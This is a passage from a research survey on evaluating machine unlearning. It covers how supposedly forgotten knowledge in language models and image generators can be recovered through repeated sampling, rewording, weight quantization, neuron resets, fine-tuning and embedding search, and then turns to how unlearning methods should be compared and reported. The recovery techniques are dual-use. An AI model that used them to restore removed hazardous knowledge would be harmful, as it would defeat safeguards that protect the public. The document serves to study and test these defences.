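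Two methods held up better in that experiment. Both leave the original model unchanged and correct its word probabilities as it generates text, so, like an output filter, they offer no protection against someone who has the weights.

A model that seems to have forgotten a fact may still reveal it if asked the same question repeatedly. Benchmarks often make a model choose its most probable next word each time, so it always gives the same reply. Deployed chatbots usually pick words at random according to their probabilities, so their replies vary. If each reply has a 2% chance of revealing a fact, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of 100 replies will reveal it. *Leak@k*, by Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, measures this risk over k replies and finds that almost all existing unlearning methods fail to remove information when tested this way.

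Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that simple rewording of WMDP questions could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Accuracy before such a rise must have been below 10%, whereas a model that lacked the knowledge would score about 25% by guessing. Accuracy that low already suggests that a model is avoiding the right option or failing to answer properly.

### Rounding the weights

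Someone who can download a model can also change the precision of its weights. People routinely do this to run large models on cheaper computers. With four bits per weight, for example, each weight takes one of 16 values.

Rounding a model's weights can accidentally undo unlearning. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, both round to 0.5 and the change disappears. Methods that try to preserve utility are especially vulnerable to this because they keep the weights close to their original values.

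*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much knowledge returns when an unlearned model's weights are rounded to lower precision, using MUSE's news articles and books. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve utility retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits. Rounding adds no information about the articles or books, so the extra knowledge must have been in the weights already.

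### Looking inside the model

An observer with the weights can also read and alter the model's internal activity as it answers. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, using public models from which other researchers had tried to remove the computer-security part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

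The Chinese outlet 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) reports that some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% on the usual WMDP test, which asks the model to choose A, B, C or D. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers, using only questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the right answer still ranked first on most of those questions.

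They found that unlearning had lowered the usual score in two ways. In some models, text about computer security acted much like a planted trigger, setting off changes that disrupted the rest of the calculation. These included the models that looked best on the usual test. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, the right answer seemed to form partway through the calculation and then be outweighed near the end. Some neurons that are active on all kinds of text had become 3 to 50 times stronger.

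These disruptions were sometimes easy to reverse. In several of the models, which have about 460,000 neurons each, resetting a few dozen neurons to their earlier state moved some of the right answers back into first place. For two other methods, Shone and Dunlap removed a single direction in which unlearning had shifted the model's internal activity. The share of right answers in first place rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

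These changes are too small and too general to teach a model hundreds of facts about computer security, so they are better evidence of remaining knowledge than a rise in accuracy after more training. The first test is easier to dispute because a model that was not trained on the subject might sometimes favor the right answer because of its wording. Comparing the 14 of 23 with the result for such a model would make it more informative.

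Developers can also use internal tests as training targets. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), which shares its main title with Wei and colleagues' earlier paper, trains a model so that a *probe*, a small classifier that reads internal activity, cannot recover the forgotten information. This approach also beat earlier methods on several other recovery tests. Those tests are more informative because a model trained to defeat one probe may still reveal the information to a different kind.

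### Training the model further

The strongest attacker can train the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared five attacks that change only the input with six tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or internal activity. Fine-tuning could undo the best current unlearning methods within 16 steps. The success rates of tampering attacks also helped predict those of new kinds of input attack, and were usually higher. Developers can therefore use tampering results as a cautious estimate of what people might achieve through inputs alone.

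If a model can answer biology questions when it is trained on biology papers after unlearning, it may have learned the answers from those papers rather than recovered knowledge it still had.

To avoid reteaching the missing answers, Doshi and Stickland trained the unlearned models on unrelated data. This restored almost all of the models' earlier performance.

Deeb and Roger used a different design in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). As 新智元 describes it, an attacker fine-tuned the model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, and Deeb and Roger then tested it on the rest. Nobody could work out the remaining facts from the ones used in fine-tuning, just as learning ten strangers' birthdays does not help anyone guess an eleventh stranger's. Accuracy on the remaining facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

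On four-option questions, the 88% figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing alone scores about 25%. If a model scored 80% before unlearning, 88% of that is about 70%. Without the 25 points from guessing, the model recovered about 45 of the 55 points that came from knowledge, or about 82%. Most of the information therefore still appears to have stayed in the weights.

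The most direct way to answer the objection is to run the same test on a model that never had the information, as Dehghani and colleagues did for deleted image classes. Suppose an unlearned model's score rises from 25% to 60% after 100 steps of training on biology papers. If a model that had never seen the topic also reaches 60%, the papers could have taught both models the answers. If it reaches only 30%, most of the unlearned model's gain came from something already in that model.

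TOFU and MUSE provide this comparison with their retrained models. For knowledge from pretraining, the comparison requires pretraining another model without the topic. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), where they pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models scored much lower on questions about those threats but no worse on unrelated tasks.

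They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much training as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. That is far more than the 16 steps in Che and colleagues' experiments, although the two studies used different models and training data. If an unlearned model recovers knowledge in a few steps that a filtered model takes thousands of steps to learn, it probably kept much of that knowledge.

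The comparison is fair only if the two models differ in the target information alone. A filter broad enough to remove most dangerous biology will also remove some harmless biology, and a model with less background knowledge learns new biology more slowly. Part of an unlearned model's head start may therefore come from knowledge that the developer meant to keep.

O'Brien and colleagues found that models pretrained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who discovers a problem afterward has to start again with filtered data. Unless the developer was going to train a new model anyway, this costs about as much as the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

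### Images, and models that read them

In image generators, researchers usually speak of erasing a concept, such as a painter's style, a cartoon character or nudity. The standard test is to prompt the model for pictures of the concept and use a classifier to count how many contain it. *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark with 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object, applies this test to each style and object in turn. Erasing Van Gogh's style, for example, should leave the model able to draw dogs and paint in other styles.

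Counting pictures has the same weakness as asking a language model fixed questions. A generator that answers "a Van Gogh landscape" with gray noise passes the forgetting test, even though one retrained without Van Gogh's paintings would still draw a landscape. Cho and colleagues compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones on UnlearnCanvas and found that, as on TOFU, models could score high without behaving like the retrained ones.

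Recovery tests for image generators can also search for an input that brings an erased concept back. The generator converts each word of a request into a list of numbers. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham, Marshall and colleagues searched directly for lists that produced the erased concept. They recovered concepts from every method they examined without changing the generator's weights.

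The objection about relearning applies here too, even though the weights stay fixed. Researchers developed this kind of search to make a generator depict something new to it, such as a particular person's pet, from a few photos. The list of numbers can therefore carry information that the generator lacks. A fair test would again need to run the same search on a generator trained without the concept.

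Models that read both images and text can lose more than one kind of ability during unlearning. *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026) describes S-MLLMUn Bench, a benchmark for these models by researchers at Hefei University of Technology. It has 1,000 fictional people, each with an artificial photo and details such as a job and salary. The questions cover people to forget, people to remember, and things anyone can see in either group's photos. The last kind matters because a model that has forgotten someone's address should still recognize their hair color in a photo. The benchmark also includes medical images of eyes as a harder test of image understanding.

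The evaluation scores separately whether the answers make sense, because a test that counted only how much private information came out would have given a very good score to a model that answered with nonsense. That model, treated with one earlier method, repeated a single word when asked where a person lived and gave the same word when asked about the hair color in a photo.

The Hefei team's own method trains the model to answer "I don't know" about the forgotten people, then discards the weight changes that conflict most with what the model should keep. The resulting model refused fluently and kept more of its ability to interpret images. But refusals only suppress the information, and the team acknowledges that questioners can still extract some of it.

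## How to compare unlearning methods

A developer could respond to a deletion request by training a chatbot to say "I don't know", or by retraining the part of a model that learned from the data. Researchers call both unlearning, but the two methods promise different things, so a single score cannot settle which is better. A ranking makes sense only if six things are the same for every method in it:

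1. the claim: data deletion, knowledge removal or suppression
2. the reference
3. the observer's access
4. the data available to the method, which could be the forget set alone, the retain set as well, or records kept from training
5. the computing budget, including the search for good settings
6. the loss of utility allowed

The claim also determines which tests are relevant. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a membership test on the forget set suits data deletion but not the removal of dangerous knowledge. A model may pass the test and still produce that knowledge because it learned the subject from documents outside the forget set.

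### Refusals and retrained shards

Suppose two developers each trained a chatbot on a newspaper's articles, which the newspaper then withdraws. The first developer trains its chatbot to refuse questions about the articles. The second used SISA, so it retrains only the model whose shard contained the articles. Testers then ask each chatbot 100 questions about the articles. The first chatbot answers none, and the second answers 20 correctly because other sources reported the same facts.

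The refusing chatbot scores better if fewer correct answers are better, but its weights still contain whatever it learned from the articles. The second chatbot behaves as if it had never seen them. Only the second developer complied if the newspaper asked for deletion, and only the first did if it asked to keep the facts out of the chatbot's answers.

The two can appear in the same table if it has a separate column for each claim and no overall rank. They can also be compared directly on suppression if the same observer asks both the same questions. In a table about deletion, the refusing chatbot is a useful control, because a test that gives it a high score is measuring refusal to answer. Yoon and colleagues note that several papers have used TOFU without its retrained model and judged forgetting by whether the model stopped reproducing the answers, a standard by which a refusing model could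 do very well.

SISA's accuracy after deletion also needs to be compared with both its accuracy before deletion and that of a single retrained network. In *MUBox*, a set of five shard models was 83.8% accurate on new images both before and after deleting 1,000 training images, while a single network retrained without those images was 93.0% accurate. Reporting only the first comparison would hide the 9.2-point gap, and reporting only the second could suggest that deletion caused it. The deletion also took 96.5% as long as full retraining, probably because 1,000 randomly chosen images fall into every shard.

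### A ranking that reverses

Yu and colleagues' experiment on removing refusals from models trained in different orders shows how easily a ranking of methods can change. They used gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO. Gradient ascent pushes down the probability of each refusal without easing off, while the other two ease off as that probability falls. NPO compares the probability with the original model's, and SimNPO does not.

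The forget score is the drop in the average log probability of a refusal. The table gives the scores for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's utility scores, show the factor by which unlearning changed the typical probability of a correct answer about TOFU's invented authors. The model was meant to keep its knowledge of these authors.

| Method | Forget score, refusals learned first | Forget score, refusals learned last | Change in kept answers, first | Change in kept answers, last |
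|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7.893 | 0.178 | 5.5 times | 1.5 times |
| NPO | 1.934 | 0.046 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| SimNPO | 1.05 | 0.293 | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |

SimNPO ranked third when the model learned the refusals first, and ranked first when it learned them last. When the model learned the refusals second or third, gradient ascent ranked first, SimNPO second and NPO third. The four training orders therefore gave three different rankings, and a paper that tested only one order could have reported any of them.

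Gradient ascent's drop from 7.893 to 0.178 is too large to dismiss easily as chance. SimNPO's lead in the last position is less certain because it is small and Yu and colleagues did not repeat this model's runs with other random seeds. SimNPO made refusals about 1.3 times less likely, compared with 1.2 times for gradient ascent.

A higher score also does not necessarily mean a closer match to retraining. Removing the refusals leaves the same three datasets in the same order, so all four models share one retrained model as their reference. That model might still refuse some requests. Suppose its refusals are three times less likely than those of the model that learned them first, a drop of about 1.1. SimNPO's drop of 1.05 would then be almost exactly right, and gradient ascent would have made refusals about 900 times too unlikely. If the right drop were 7, gradient ascent would be closest.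 The published scores do not include a retrained model, so they cannot show which method came closest.

The allowed loss of utility can also change which method ranks best. If the probability of correct answers about the authors may at most double or halve, gradient ascent exceeds the limit when the refusals came first, and NPO ranks best. When the refusals came last, all three methods stay within the limit and SimNPO still ranks best.

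The results were different for another measure of utility, accuracy on math problems. When the model learned the refusals first, accuracy rose by 39 percentage points after gradient ascent and fell by 7 after SimNPO. Such a large change in either direction is hard to judge against the original model alone. Yoon and colleagues recommend comparing utility with the reference model, which would show whether a model that never learned the refusals would also be much better at math.

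### Two large studies that disagree

*MUBox* compared 23 methods for image classifiers in six deletion scenarios, using 11 measures and the settings from each method's original paper. In the earlier *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on five image datasets and two kinds of network. They gave each method 300 tuning trials and then ran it from 10 different starting points, using over 100,000 models in total.

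Both studies included entries from the NeurIPS competition. Masked Small Gradients resets the weights that seem to matter least and then trains on the retain set. Convolution Transpose swaps the rows and columns of the network's image filters and then trains on the retain set. Cadet and colleagues found these two the best overall, ahead of the competition's winning entry. Both were in the top group for resisting a simple membership test in all nine combinations of dataset and network, and both also did well against U-LiRA.

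*MUBox* found the reverse order. After 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images were deleted, a retrained network was 92.9% accurate on new images and the competition winner was 92.3% accurate. Accuracy fell to 84.2% with Masked Small Gradients and to 65.6% with Convolution Transpose.

Tuning is the most likely explanation. Both methods damage the network and then repair it with further training. On CIFAR-10, the tuned versions took about 15% and 6% as long as retraining, while the versions in *MUBox* took about 2% each, which may have been too little time for the repair. The studies also used different forget sets and computers, so this explanation is not certain.

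Cadet and colleagues chose settings partly by how closely each method matched a retrained model's accuracy. A developer who had that model would not need unlearning, so the study's results show what the methods can do with nearly ideal settings. *MUBox* shows what can happen when someone applies published settings to a new task. Those settings can also be hard to find. Of the 49 papers *MUBox* reviewed, 57% had released code, and only 43% of those gave full instructions for running it.

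### Testing the measurements themselves

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested whether the unlearning measures used for language models are reliable. They trained 30 small Llama models on facts about some of TOFU's invented authors and 30 without those facts, varying the wording and the training settings. A faithful measure should tell the two groups apart, so they scored each measure by the chance that it rates a random model from the first group as knowing more than a random one from the second. Guessing scores 0.5.

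They then tested the measures' robustness on about 400 unlearned models. A robust measure should not show more knowledge after a model's weights are rounded to four bits, or show an unlearned model relearning the forgotten facts faster than a retrained one.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness to rounding | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
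| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference from the model's error | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength, which performed best, measures how little of an answer a tester has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. The truth ratio, on which TOFU's forget quality depends, was the most faithful but much less robust to relearning. Faithfulness is a limited standard, however, because the two groups of models either trained on the facts or did not, whereas an unlearned model may have partial knowledge that is harder to detect.

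Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods by the harmonic mean of three scores, which is low if any one score is low. The memorization score is high when the model shows little knowledge of the forget set, the privacy score is high when membership tests give results like those for a retrained model, and the utility score measures the model's other abilities. The table shows four of the methods. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The last column is the harmonic mean of the memorization and utility scores alone.

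| Model | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Leaving privacy out of the score moves GradDiff from last place to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. The retrained model, which is the reference, would then score below six of the eight methods. A formula that ranks it so low must be wrong for data deletion, because it rewards removing more than retraining would, but it could be reasonable for suppression.

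The choice of settings may also have favored some methods. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by memorization and utility, because computing privacy scores requires a retrained model that a developer would not normally have. This favors versions that forget too much, which then get worse privacy scores. That may partly explain the low ranks of AltPO and GradDiff.

### Curves and equal tuning

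Most unlearning methods have a setting, such as the learning rate, that trades forgetting against utility. Suppose that at a loss of 1 point of accuracy, method A comes within 6 points of the retrained model and method B within 9. At a loss of 5 points, A comes within 5 and B within 2. A is then better for a developer who can lose only 1 point of accuracy, and B for one who can lose 5, which a single score for each method would hide.

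The alternative is to plot forgetting against utility for every setting and keep the *Pareto frontier*, the results that no other result beats on both measures. For data deletion, the forgetting axis should show distance from the retrained model, since otherwise a method can score better by forgetting too much. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports the frontier over all tested settings, because any rule for picking one setting per method can change the ranking. But it uses the same random seed for every method, so its curves do not show how much the results vary by chance.

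Frontiers can exaggerate small differences. Cadet and colleagues ranked methods by how often they were in the top group, and Masked Small Gradients came first. Yet it was never on the frontier, because in every combination some other method was at least slightly better on both measures. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set was on the frontier three times.

Recent comparisons confirm that it is unfair to compare methods under the same settings. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested nine methods on models that read images and text, and found that one shared configuration could support opposite conclusions about which method was better. Without separate tuning, many settings damaged the knowledge to be kept as much as the knowledge to be forgotten. *ShadowBench* (2026) instead tried five learning rates for each method, saved the model after each pass, for up to three passes, and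 rejected versions that still produced the forgotten answer before picking from the frontier.

The number of attempts each method gets also affects the comparison. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) tried 12 combinations of settings for fine-tuning and 36 for each of two other methods. If the methods were equally good and each attempt's score varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 36 attempts would beat the best of 12 by about half a point on average. The methods also used different data, with fine-tuning using the retain set and the other two using the forget set and a tenth of the retain set.

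Tuning can take longer than unlearning. If each of Cadet and colleagues' 300 trials for Masked Small Gradients took 15% as long as retraining, the search took as long as about 45 retrainings. That is worthwhile only if the same settings work for many later requests. Evaluating each trial can also be expensive. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), one full evaluation cost about $180 in fees for the language model that judged the answers, so 27 trials would have cost almost $5,000 per method. The paper used a cheaper measure for tuning instead.

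*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) selects settings without a retrained model, by choosing the version with the best accuracy on new data. This is closer to a developer's actual situation, but it may favor versions that have barely changed, since the original model is usually accurate too. Whatever rule they use, researchers should choose settings on one forget set and report results on another, so that they don't mistake lucky results for good methods.

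### Repeated runs, hard cases and repeated requests

Because an average can hide complete failures, Cadet and colleagues counted a method as failing unless it produced a usable model from all 10 starting points. The Fisher Forgetting method failed in all nine combinations of dataset and network. Retraining also needed repeated runs to serve as a baseline. On CIFAR-100, a membership test flagged 10% of the forget set as training data in all 10 retrained models, although none had trained on those images.

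The choice of examples to forget can also reverse a ranking. *MUBox* compared each unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set with a retrained model's. Two of the methods were PGU, which limits its updates to protect the retain set, and SalUn, which retrains selected weights with random labels on the forget set. When the forget set contained random images, PGU was 4.6 percentage points too accurate and SalUn 8.5. When it contained the images hardest for the original model, PGU was 25.8 points too accurate and SalUn 8.6.

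*MUBox* calls these hard images the "best case" for unlearning and the easiest images the "worst case", because a model can recognize easy images without having seen them. Measured by the accuracy gap, the labels should be reversed, since leaving the model unchanged produces a gap of 32.7 points on the hard images and only 6.9 on the easy ones. A paper that reports a worst case should therefore state which measure it used to identify it.

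Tests of a single deletion also favor fast methods over retraining, because a developer can save up many requests and retrain once for all of them. If each unlearning run takes 15% as long as retraining, seven separate runs take longer than one retraining. Errors may also build up across runs. Grimes and colleagues' experiments suggest that repeated deletions can ruin a model, and Cadet and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test them.

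### Simple baselines

Including the unchanged model in a comparison shows what a method would score if it did nothing. In the test on 1,000 random images in *MUBox*, six methods left accuracy on the forget set at 100%, the same as the unchanged model, while a retrained model scored 90.1%. One of the six, SCRUB, also scored close to the unchanged model on most of the membership tests. With their published settings, these methods had almost no visible effect on the deleted images, so their high accuracy on new images does not show that they can unlearn without losing accuracy.

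A retrained model is the reference for how much an unlearning method should forget. Fine-tuning on the retain set is a simple baseline for testing whether a more complicated method adds anything. Cadet and colleagues found that it matched retrained accuracy as reliably as any method they tested. Gradient ascent, another common baseline, was never in their top group, so beating it is weak evidence of progress.

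For language models, an output filter should also be a baseline. A filter that blocked every answer about the forgotten authors and nothing else would score almost perfectly on any test that measured only the answers users received. A method said to do more than suppress answers has to beat the filter on something the filter cannot change, such as the information left in the weights.

### A reporting checklist

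The right-hand column applies the checklist to SimNPO as Dorna and colleagues tested it.

| Item | What to report | SimNPO in this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Deletion, knowledge removal or suppression | Mainly deletion, but the stated goal also includes removing related abilities |
| Reference | The model to match and how it was made | A model fine-tuned without the forget set |
| Observer | What the tester can see and change | A tester who can read the model's probabilities |
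| Data | Everything the method uses | The forget set and the retain set |
| Tuning | Number of trials and the rule for choosing | Up to 27 trials, chosen by memorization and utility |
| Computing | Time and storage, including tuning | One graphics processor, with no running time in the ranking |
| Utility | Results beside the reference's, and the loss allowed | 1.00, against 0.99 for the retrained model, with no fixed limit |
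| Repeated runs | The range over seeds and training orders | One score without a range |
| Hard cases | The worst results as well as the average | Averages only |
| Repeated requests | Results after a series of deletions | One deletion |
| Baselines | No change, retraining and an output filter | The first two |

The entry for data matters because the name "SimNPO" covers more than one method. Dorna and colleagues' version also trains on the retain set and adjusts for the length of each answer, while Yu and colleagues' version uses only the forget set and doesn't adjust for length. If one version ranks first in a study, that result is therefore not evidence about the other version.

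SimNPO's lead over RMU, 0.53 to 0.52, is also too small to rely on without repeated runs. For a deletion request, SimNPO's first place matters less than its privacy score, which is 0.63 rather than 1.00. Its memorization score almost equals the retrained model's, but the two models still differed on the membership tests.
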